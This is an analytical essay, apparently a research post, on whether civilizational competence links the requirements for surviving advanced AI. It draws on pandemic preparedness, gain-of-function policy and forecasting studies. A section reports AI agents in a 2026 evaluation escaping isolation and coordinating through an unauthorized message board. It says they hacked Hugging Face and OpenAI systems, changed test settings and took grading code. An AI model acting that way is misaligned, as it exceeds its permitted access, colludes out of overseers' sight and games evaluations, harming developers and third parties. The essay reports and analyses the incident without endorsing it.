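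*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes a 2025 study that used the original 2019 scores and analyzed islands separately. Among non-island countries, higher scores predicted fewer deaths even after adjustment for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. Scores did not predict deaths among the 47 islands. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, and many did well despite poor scores because they could close their borders. Islands with weak institutions faced an easier problem, and a low-competence world might survive AI for the same reason.

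The most recent of these studies suggests that the preparedness index mainly distinguishes rich countries from poorer ones. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all the countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced economies and emerging markets separately, the association was no longer statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index is better read as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

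This result supports the idea of a general factor but makes the factor less useful for forecasting. It means that much of the evidence for broad competence comes from differences between rich and poor countries. It doesn't prove that preparedness is irrelevant among rich countries, because any link is harder to detect in smaller groups.

### Countries are not possible futures

That gap is a problem for applying these studies to AI. Taller children in a primary school know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among children of the same age the correlation mostly disappears, and nobody would predict a child's vocabulary next year by guessing how tall she will be. Similarly, stable rich countries have better courts, hospitals and tax offices than countries recovering from civil war, but that is weak evidence about whether the institutions of one rich country will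 succeed or fail together on a new problem.

The hidden-variable argument is about possible futures of a single world, in which a few companies and states make most of the important decisions about AI. The requirements share a cause in the sense the argument needs only if companies and governments tend to handle AI well in the same futures. Denmark's advantage over Bolivia is the same in all those futures. The futures differ in who wins an election, who runs the leading AI company, or whether the American and Chinese governments trust each other enough to make an agreement.

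Some of these events could affect many requirements at once. A president who took the danger seriously might fund alignment research, restrain reckless companies and negotiate with rivals, so the correlation across futures could be higher than the correlation across countries. It could also be lower, because the governance indicators show that good institutions tend to occur together within a country, while survival may depend on institutions in different countries. A laboratory in California and a ministry in Beijing may both need to act well, and these studies provide no evidence that either is more likely to act well when the other does.

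A closer test would follow the same countries over time and check whether their institutions improve and decline together. Hanson and Sigman's yearly estimates cover more than half a century and could help with this, but they would only show how states change in ordinary conditions, whereas very capable AI might put every institution under pressure at once.

### Incentives in each domain

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives an account of institutional failure that does not rely on a general level of competence. He calls a system adequate, with respect to some goal, if it has already taken the obvious opportunities to achieve that goal. Whether it has done so depends on the incentives of the people in it.

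Yudkowsky's standard example of a system that is hard to beat is the stock market. Anyone who notices that a heavily traded share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which raises the price, so few such bargains remain. The Bank of Japan had no comparable mechanism, because its policymakers did not get rich by being right and outsiders could not profit by correcting them. Yudkowsky agreed with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money and costing the country enormous sums. He took the economy's improvement after the bank changed course in 2013 as support for their view.

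His medical examples are similar. American hospitals kept giving some infants who could not digest food an intravenous formula whose fats damaged their livers, long after doctors had reason to think another formula was safer. When an ordinary light box failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, he lit their home with more than a hundred bulbs. This seemed to work, and he could find no study of it.

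Yudkowsky traced such failures to three kinds of cause. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing from making it well. Sometimes those who know the answer have no credible way to convince those who need it. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can leave on their own. For example, a scientist who stops trying to publish in prestigious journals will lose out on jobs to scientists who continue, even if all of them would prefer a different system.

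On this account, a civilization can price shares very well and feed sick infants badly, even when equally intelligent people work on both. Its performance in one domain predicts its performance in another only if the incentives are similar. This fits the contrast Yudkowsky and Soares drew in 2025 between AI companies and aviation regulators. When an airliner crashes, the public finds out at once, investigators can usually establish why, and both airlines and regulators suffer for it.

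The theory doesn't make Yudkowsky an optimist, and its three causes apply easily to AI. The first company to deploy a risky system keeps most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Outsiders can't easily tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one. And a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. If this kind of competition explains why companies skimp on safety research, hide bad news and lobby against regulation, then many of Soares's requirements share a cause, and the one-factor arithmetic may still apply to them. But the shared cause would then be a set of incentives specific to AI, and h would be the probability that those incentives change. The response to Covid-19 is weak evidence about that probability, much weaker than the conduct of AI companies.

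This kind of theory can also explain too much. Anyone who looks for bad incentives after a failure will probably find some, and good incentives are as easy to find after a success. Yudkowsky's examples show that particular institutions fail badly, but not how often domains with similar incentives produce similar results, which a forecaster would need to know.

### One general capacity and three specific ones

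Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* combines the two ideas. It describes three "security factors" that determine how well civilization copes with a given version of the alignment problem. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when going further would be unsafe.

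He compares the task to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are coated in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that reveals it, and capability restraint is the explorers' willingness to wait until the way is clear. Even an excellent lamp is little use to explorers who can't see the slime or won't wait. The cave also contains several expeditions, representing developers who may differ in how careful they are.

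Carlsmith thinks that what he calls backdrop capacity, or how well civilization functions in general, influences all three security factors, sometimes indirectly. Backdrop capacity includes economic growth, education, the quality of public debate, trustworthy institutions, the ability to resolve conflicts, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. The factors also affect each other, because knowing when a system is dangerous helps people make it safe. His model therefore has a general factor, specific factors and direct links between them, but he does not estimate how strong any of these are.

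A small calculation shows why their strength matters. Suppose each of the three security factors has a 20 percent chance of being good enough, and humanity survives only if all three are. If they are independent, the probability of survival is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they are really one thing, it is 20 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that backdrop capacity is high, that each factor then has a 60 percent chance of being good enough, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance. Each factor still has a 20 percent chance overall (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), but survival now has a probability of:

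0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 4.4 percent

The table varies the influence of backdrop capacity and keeps each factor's overall chance at 20 percent. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance for each factor if backdrop capacity is high | Chance if it is low | Correlation between any two factors | All three are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 40% | 15% | 0.06 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.25 | 4.4% |
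| 80% | 5% | 0.56 | 10.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.25, the estimate is more than five times the product but less than a quarter of the single probability. Most social scientists would consider a correlation of 0.56 strong, but it raises the estimate only about halfway to 20 percent. A forecaster who finds that institutions are clearly correlated has good reason to reject the product, but would still overestimate the chance of survival by treating competence as one thing.

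Soares's fourteen requirements could all fall under Carlsmith's three headings. If each heading is a single ability, the estimate depends on how many of the three humanity needs. Deciding not to build superintelligence, for example, would take risk evaluation and restraint but little safety progress. In the middle row of the table, the chance that those two are good enough is 8 percent, nearly double the chance that all three are. If competence were one thing, dropping the need for safety progress would not change the estimate, because any world that could hold back could also solve alignment.

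## What does the record say about how competent the world will be?

The examples so far have assumed a value for h, the probability of a competent world. A forecaster has to estimate h from evidence, and that evidence matters more if the requirements share a cause. If they all depend on competence, a botched pandemic response lowers the estimated chance of meeting every requirement on the list, whereas it would not be evidence about AI if the requirements were independent.

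### How one observation moves h

In the earlier example, h is 20 percent, a competent world meets any one requirement 99 percent of the time, and a low-competence world does so 30 percent of the time. Suppose the world passes one test of the same kind. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 are competent, and 198 of those pass. Of the 800 low-competence worlds, 240 pass. So 198 of the 438 worlds that pass are competent, and h rises to 45 percent. A second success raises it to 73 percent.

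A failure has a much larger effect than a success. Of the 200 competent worlds, 2 fail the test, compared with 560 of the others, so a single failure cuts h to 0.4 percent. Each success multiplies the odds of a competent world by 3.3 (0.99/0.3), while each failure divides them by 70 (0.7/0.01). After one failure, it takes four successes to bring h back above 20 percent.

If a competent world meets each requirement only 90 percent of the time, one success raises h to 43 percent, almost as much as before. One failure lowers h less than before, to 3.4 percent, because competent worlds now fail more often.

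This is a problem for anyone who relies on the survival floor. The floor stays near h only if a competent world almost never fails, but the more reliable such a world is, the stronger the evidence from a single failure that ours is not competent. Assuming that a competent world makes more mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because it will then often fail at least one requirement on a long list. After one failed test, the chance of meeting ten further requirements is 0.3 percent if a competent world is 99 percent reliable, and 1.2 percent if it is 90 percent reliable.

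An optimist can reply that the failed test didn't measure the kind of competence AI requires. Suppose there is only some chance that a test depends on that competence, and that otherwise both worlds are equally likely to pass it. The table shows how an h of 20 percent changes when a competent world is 99 percent reliable.

| Chance that the test measures the relevant competence | h after a success | h after a failure |
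|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 25% | 26% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

Even a little doubt about whether a failure is relevant makes it much weaker evidence against the world's competence. Countries' performance on one problem only moderately predicts their performance on another, so the middle rows are more realistic for evidence from outside AI.

### The evidence Soares relied on

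In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares cited the 2016 American election and the world's response to the coronavirus as reasons to expect people to mishandle the last stage of AI development. Carlsmith agreed that both were instructive.

The election is the weaker evidence because voters disagree about whether its result was a failure, and an election has no agreed solution. Someone who thinks the result was bad may reasonably expect worse government afterwards, but that is a judgment about particular leaders.

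The pandemic is a better test because nearly everyone wanted fewer deaths. Soares complained that the American government had banned private Covid-19 tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. If a competent world is 99 percent reliable and these were three independent failures, each would divide the odds of a competent world by 70, leaving h below one in a million. But they all involved one government in the same emergency, and a shortage of supplies or a few bad officials could explain more than one of them. Counting them separately repeats the original mistake of treating related events as independent.

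The same emergency also produced a great success. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) credits the Covid-19 response with developing and deploying tests, treatments and vaccines at unprecedented speed. A pessimist can therefore cite the testing, and an optimist the vaccines, as evidence of how competent the same civilization is.

### The bet on gain-of-function research

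Soares's 2021 bet is better evidence, because he made it before he knew the outcome. He called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot. In AI, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that could prompt society to act. Soares bet that society would not act on the biological one. He answered "Lol no" and "Not even close" when he considered whether the world would conclusively stop gain-of-function research, and whether it would build and maintain the means to develop and deploy vaccines quickly.

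On gain-of-function research, the American government has since gone much further than that answer suggests. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began to carry out the order through notices listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

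The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the ban permanent policy for the most dangerous work on July 20, 2026. It forbids federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines, or recreating one that no longer exists, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must first review experiments that only might have such a result. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences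 Research* (2026).

Soares still wins the bet as he worded it, because he asked about a conclusive, worldwide end. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organizations would require a new law. It doesn't require institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, but it strongly encourages them to and warns that refusing may affect their chances of getting federal money later. It also encourages other countries to adopt similar oversight. Designing a dangerous organism entirely on a computer generally remains legal.

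The ban was also not yet fully in place when it appeared. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the implementation date. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance, and keeps the 2025 suspension in force until the new system is ready.

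People disagree about whether the ban is a sign of competence. The American Society for Microbiology said in a public statement, quoted by CIDRAP, that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. One of the society's officers wanted the government to spend money on safer laboratories instead. If the microbiologists are right, Soares's example of what a sensible civilization would do could leave it less prepared for the next pandemic.

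The ban weakens Soares's inference from gain-of-function research to AI, because one important government has now stopped paying for that research over the microbiologists' objections. But the business interests in AI are as strong as he said, and the policy came roughly six and a half years after the virus appeared. If AI rules took as long to follow a warning shot in July 2026, they would arrive at the beginning of 2033.

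### The bet on vaccines

His prediction about vaccines has been more accurate. In 2021 governments and their partners launched the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, reported in January 2026 that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research spending had continued to fall through the 2024 financial year, with the steepest cuts to work on treatments, and most candidate products were stuck in early stages.

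Larger cuts followed in 2025, when the United States, Britain, Germany and France all reduced their funding for international health and research. The American government closed Project NextGen, a program to develop better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and a group of centers looking for antiviral drugs. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, criticized the decision by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to end nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, the country's infectious-disease institute told its staff to delete references to pandemic preparedness from its website.

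Health officials know that they lack funding for emergencies. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July 2026 the agencies requested $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other health emergencies. If funding stays flat, they will get about $20 billion. The agency that develops and buys emergency vaccines and drugs had $1.8 billion for 2026 and wanted $13.7 billion for 2027. In the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the head of an antiviral research group puts the economic losses from Covid-19 at more than $16 trillion. The agencies' whole request is about a third of one percent of that.

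Soares's prediction was not entirely right. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet a high WHO standard, vaccine factories on the continent are expanding, and Rwanda has written the 100 Days Mission into its national plan. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. But WHO member states have yet to finish its annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were aiming for May 2027.

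The world therefore built some of the capacity Soares had in mind and then failed to maintain it, mostly for political reasons. Mona Nemer, who chairs the secretariat, wrote that her greatest concern was the growing gap between what science can do and what politics and finance allow. An AI pessimist could similarly fear that researchers might find a way to align AI but governments and companies would neglect it.

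The outcomes on vaccines and gain-of-function research are hard to place on one scale of competence. Within little more than a year, the same American administration restricted dangerous virus research, as Soares would have wanted, and cut vaccine research, as he had feared. Distrust of the scientific establishment could explain both decisions, and it might also lead a government to restrict AI, which would be an example of Carlsmith's helpful overcaution.

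### Problems the world has solved

Carlsmith contrasted the pandemic with the reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which show that institutional momentum and commercial interests don't always win. These reactions are less useful for estimating h, since many people think they were excessive. If a frightened public can stop a technology without understanding its risks, that mainly raises t, the chance that a low-competence world survives.

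Smallpox is a clearer success. The WHO intensified its vaccination campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

The Montreal Protocol is closer to the AI problem because it restricted a profitable industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit the gases. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, production of the gases fell by almost 99 percent, and the ozone layer is recovering.

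Both successes came under conditions that may not hold for AI. Smallpox infected only humans, its symptoms were easy to see, and no industry profited from it. An effective vaccine had existed since 1796. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, whereas an AI company that gives up its most capable systems has to sell something less capable. In both cases, people had decades to learn from failed or inadequate efforts.

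Those second chances make a success much weaker evidence of competence. Suppose each world can try a task up to five times, with the same chance of success each time. A competent world will almost certainly succeed, but a low-competence world with a 30 percent chance per attempt will also succeed 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An eventual success therefore raises h only from 20 to 23 percent, while a success at the first attempt would have raised it to 45 percent. The Montreal Protocol and smallpox eradication are good evidence that humanity can eventually solve hard global problems, but Soares's requirements may allow only one attempt.

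### Choosing what to compare AI with

Both sides choose cases for good reasons. Soares chose the pandemic because it was a recent global emergency whose lessons governments could see. Carlsmith chose nuclear accidents because reactors, like AI, were a new technology that frightened people. Smallpox and the ozone layer come to mind because humanity succeeded, and the early Covid-19 tests because they were a scandal. These examples are not a random sample, and a forecaster who starts with the outcome can find a precedent for almost any value of h.

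A fairer method is to decide which features matter before looking at how each case turned out. A close precedent for AI would involve a fast-moving danger, large profits, and rivals who must cooperate. Ozone depletion involved profits and rivals, but the danger grew slowly. The pandemic moved quickly, but no powerful industry wanted the virus to spread. Gain-of-function research could cause sudden disaster, but little money depends on it.

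None of these cases is a true precedent for a problem that humanity as a whole gets only one chance to solve. History could not contain an example of humanity failing at such a problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Incidents involving AI itself avoid some of these difficulties, and a serious incident occurred in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn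 how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents also attacked their own developer, OpenAI. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the test's settings, and retrieve private grading code.

The incident provides evidence about OpenAI's competence at containing its agents and about other people's competence at responding once it had failed. The failure counts against a leading developer's competence at a task much closer to those on Soares's list than testing for a virus is. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, so this isn't quite the carelessness Soares predicted in 2021, when he thought a developer might plausibly run very capable AI on internet-connected computers without restraint.

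Soares had also predicted that society would squander any AI warning shot. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he expected that a warning probably wouldn't even dent the institutional momentum behind AI research, and that researchers would dismiss a failure by saying the system was too stupid to know better. OpenAI didn't dismiss the break-in, and called it a "warning shot".

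The break-in at a software platform is an imperfect test of Soares's claim because it did so little harm. Soares and Carlsmith were arguing about incidents that did at least a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith's example of a shock that would change everything involved 50 million deaths. A weak response to the break-in wouldn't show that governments would ignore a catastrophe, but a strong one would count heavily against Soares, because he thought even far greater harm wouldn't be enough to make people act.

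### What governments did next

California's response is the easiest to connect to the incident. The state sued OpenAI on November 16 and called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate protections, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court could order OpenAI to act but has not yet decided the case.

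The European Commission is also responding to such incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had already asked them how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

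Since August 2, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers passed the act long before the break-in, so only the use of these powers would be a response to the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

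It is harder to tell whether the break-in led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The signing came two months after the break-in, which is consistent with a causal link but doesn't establish one. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

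Britain's proposal has the loosest connection. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of incidents, among other things. So far the compact is only a proposal. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

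| Step | Link to the break-in | Legal force on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Direct | A ruling would bind OpenAI, but there is none yet |
| European investigations | Prompted by this and similar incidents | The AI Act is binding, but the Commission has only planned the investigations |
| White House accord | Possible, from the timing | Voluntary |
| December and January deadlines | Same as the accord | Part of the voluntary commitments |
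| Manchester Compact | Loose | None, since it is a proposal |

### Two readings of the same five months

A pessimist can point out that none of these steps put a new binding limit on AI in the five months after the break-in. The powers that might constrain companies, in Europe and in California's courts, come from laws that already existed. The American government, which has authority over most of the leading companies, settled for promises that mainly concern how companies check themselves. None of the steps requires anyone to stop building more capable systems. Announcements like these take little effort, so even a low-competence world would probably make them. On this reading, Soares was right about how little a warning would change, even though he was wrong that nobody would react.

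An optimist would start by pointing out that the incident was a much smaller shock than Covid-19, and that a competent society would not halt an industry after every serious break-in. Even so, METR published an independent investigation within weeks, the Commission was asking questions by October, and a state went to court in November. The Commission could hardly have finished a careful case in September, six weeks after gaining its new powers. Companies also disclosed embarrassing failures that they could have tried to hide, and regulators need that kind of information. Gain-of-function policy took more than five years to reach even a suspension of funding, so five months is too soon to say that governments have wasted this warning.

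How far h should move depends on how often each kind of world would produce what happened. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist both start with h at 20 percent. The pessimist thinks a containment failure like OpenAI's would occur in 20 percent of competent worlds and 60 percent of low-competence ones, and that the official response would follow 90 percent of such failures in competent worlds and 80 percent in low-competence ones. The pessimist's h then falls to about 9 percent. The optimist thinks the failure would occur in 50 percent of competent worlds, since even they would be learning to contain a new technology, and in 70 percent of low-competence ones. The optimist also thinks the response would follow 90 percent of failures in competent worlds and 50 percent in low-competence ones, so the optimist's h rises to about 24 percent.

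All eight of these likelihoods are invented, but they show where the readers disagree. The readers give the response the same 90 percent chance in a competent world. They differ over how often such an incident would happen in a competent world, and over how likely a response would be in an incompetent one. Past pandemics and treaties offer little help with either question. Evidence of enforcement would help with the second, because an audit is easy to announce in a low-competence world but less likely to be enforced there if it costs a leading company money.

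## Is the correlation in the world or in the person making the estimate?

A traveler has to catch three trains in a row, each run by a different company. Heavy snow would make all three late, so the delays would have a common cause in the world. Now suppose the weather is fine but the traveler's timetable is two years old. The companies set their schedules independently, but the traveler may still be wrong about all three trains. On finding that the first has already left, the traveler should trust the timetable less for the second and third.

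In both cases, multiplying three separate probabilities gives the wrong answer, and the formula for two kinds of world applies. In the snow case, h is the probability of a clear day, and in the timetable case, h is the probability that the timetable is still current. The remedies differ because clearing the tracks makes all the trains more punctual, while a new timetable improves only the traveler's estimate.

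Soares's requirements could be correlated in the world or in his estimates of them. Low civilizational competence would make many of the requirements fail together. Any errors in his beliefs about how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI systems will improve and how governments will behave could also be correlated, even if these things don't influence each other, because he reached all three beliefs through the same way of thinking.

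### A question about whose picture is right

Carlsmith made this distinction in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought the ease of alignment was largely uncorrelated, "in a metaphysical sense", with how well society responds or when very capable AI arrives. The best link he could find was trust in Yudkowsky's judgment. Yudkowsky expects alignment to be hard and society to respond badly, so evidence that he is right about one is some reason to believe him about the other.

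Carlsmith also sketched an argument with only two premises: very capable AI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are right about how dangerous that would be. Suppose a reader gives the first premise 80 percent and the second 25 percent, and thinks that such AI, if it arrives, carries a 95 percent risk if MIRI is right and a 5 percent risk if it is wrong. The total risk is then 22 percent. If the reader raises the probability that MIRI is right to 50 percent, the total rises to 40 percent, although the reader has learned nothing new about any particular requirement.

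One of Carlsmith's examples mixes the two kinds of correlation. A chief executive announces a very specific plan for making a company succeed. The steps are more likely to succeed together than an outsider might think, partly because the executive has the power to push them through and partly because the executive may have known in advance which steps would work. The power helps cause the steps to succeed, whereas the foresight only makes the prediction more reliable.

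### What the reviewers' answers have in common

If a general outlook shapes people's answers, someone who is optimistic about one premise should tend to be optimistic about the others. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, looks for this pattern among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, about a dozen people who had given their own probabilities for his six premises. It converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, which spreads out values close to 0 and 100 percent, and calculates the correlation for each of the 15 pairs of premises. Thirteen of the correlations were positive. If the signs were independent coin tosses, there would be a 0.4 percent chance of getting two or fewer negatives.

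The author advised readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five pairs, so the 0.4 percent figure is wrong. Even a correct figure would be the probability of such data if there were no pattern, which is different from the probability that there is no pattern. The author also asked in a footnote whether the essay would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

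The author also had to adjust the data, leaving out one anonymous reviewer and filling in Soares's row by spreading his two 95 percent answers from the shorter list over the last five premises. This makes Soares look almost equally pessimistic about all five, which probably raises the correlations in such a small sample.

The essay suggests two habits of mind that could produce the pattern. Someone who thinks many things change abruptly may expect both alignment to be hard and misaligned AI to overpower humanity. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives may expect companies to build dangerous systems and deploy them carelessly.

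The second habit shows that the two kinds of correlation can overlap. If incentives overwhelm safeguards, those incentives are a common cause in the world, and a reviewer who is unsure how strong the incentives are should expect those premises to hold or fail together. Trust in Yudkowsky is different, because his being right doesn't cause a company to do anything. We can't use the reviewers' answers to distinguish these explanations, because the answers would look much the same if the premises were unconnected in reality and some reviewers were gloomier than others.

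### When a surprise should change whom you trust

Soares relied partly on this second kind of correlation when he advised forecasters to make their probabilities more extreme as a list goes on. He argued that if the first one or two stages on a list written in advance come true, the process that produced the whole list probably had some predictive power. Carlsmith agreed, and applied the point to his example of the lottery, the lightning and the shark. Anyone who did win the lottery shortly before New Year's Day should start to suspect that the forecaster had uncanny foresight, and should worry about the shark, even though lotteries have no effect on sharks.

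*Multiple stages of fallacy* compares this to trading shares. A trader bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if the reasons for the four trades have nothing in common. The trader has learned that market prices are better than their own judgment, but not why, and so is no better at valuing Boeing than before.

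According to the essay, this is the main reason why multiplying stages gives answers that are too low. A forecaster can imagine that one belief is false, but finds it much harder to imagine deferring to an opponent whose reasoning they don't share. The probabilities for the later stages should reflect that deference.

The author also found a mathematical version of the argument, about an idealized reasoner called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with everything the reasoner takes as given. The probability of the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, then approaches 100 percent, even if the statements have no logical connection to each other. But this result is about endless lists, so a forecaster can't use it to decide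 how far to trust a rival after two or three stages.

When there are only a few rival pictures, the shift between them depends on how much their probabilities for the early stages differ. Carlsmith and Soares gave 65 and 85 percent to the first premise, that the dangerous kind of system would be possible by 2070. A reader who trusted both pictures equally, and then learned that such systems had arrived, should raise the probability of Soares's picture only to 57 percent (0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65)). If the first four premises all came true, it would rise to 84 percent, and the premise that alignment is hard would account for the largest step. Fast progress in AI is therefore weak evidence for Soares's views on alignment and society.

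A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 offers a partial check. Its 169 participants included experts in particular risks and "superforecasters" with proven records of accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters have generally put AI risk lower than Carlsmith does, so this result is a reason to trust them somewhat less on the subject. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and a person can foresee rapid progress without special insight into whether it will end badly.

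### Drawing each step from a different person

One well-known low estimate of AI risk comes from a method that removes this correlation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that people invent artificial general intelligence. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk about each step of a six-step argument adapted from Carlsmith's. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and the product of the six averages is 18.7 percent.

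Bates thought that this figure concealed how much the respondents disagreed. A computer model picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. A single very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it because no answer can exceed 100 percent. About half of the products were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or more. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 percent. The essay won a third prize, but Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

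One reader objected that a person who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the rest, and invented two forecasters to show the effect. Aida gives each of the six steps 10 percent, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99 percent, so his total is 94 percent. Someone who trusts them equally, and thinks one of them is right about all six steps, should put the risk at 47 percent. Choosing between their estimates separately for each step gives 64 equally likely combinations, 62 of which mix the two forecasters' estimates, and the average risk falls to 2.6 percent.

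The table makes the same comparison for Carlsmith's and Soares's answers to the six premises and for Bates's survey. All the figures are ordinary averages.

| Whose answers | Each step drawn separately | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn | 2.6% | 47% |
| Carlsmith and Soares | 23% | 37% |
| Bates's respondents | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Bates called the objection the strongest one against the method, but did not think it fatal. As far as Bates knew, nobody had made a strong theoretical case that the steps were correlated. The survey answers showed more correlation than chance would produce, but most of it involved the step about alignment. Merging steps that seemed to overlap had barely changed the headline figure. Another reader proposed keeping each respondent's answers together as a test. When Bates did this, the headline figure rose from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Bates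 considered that error tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

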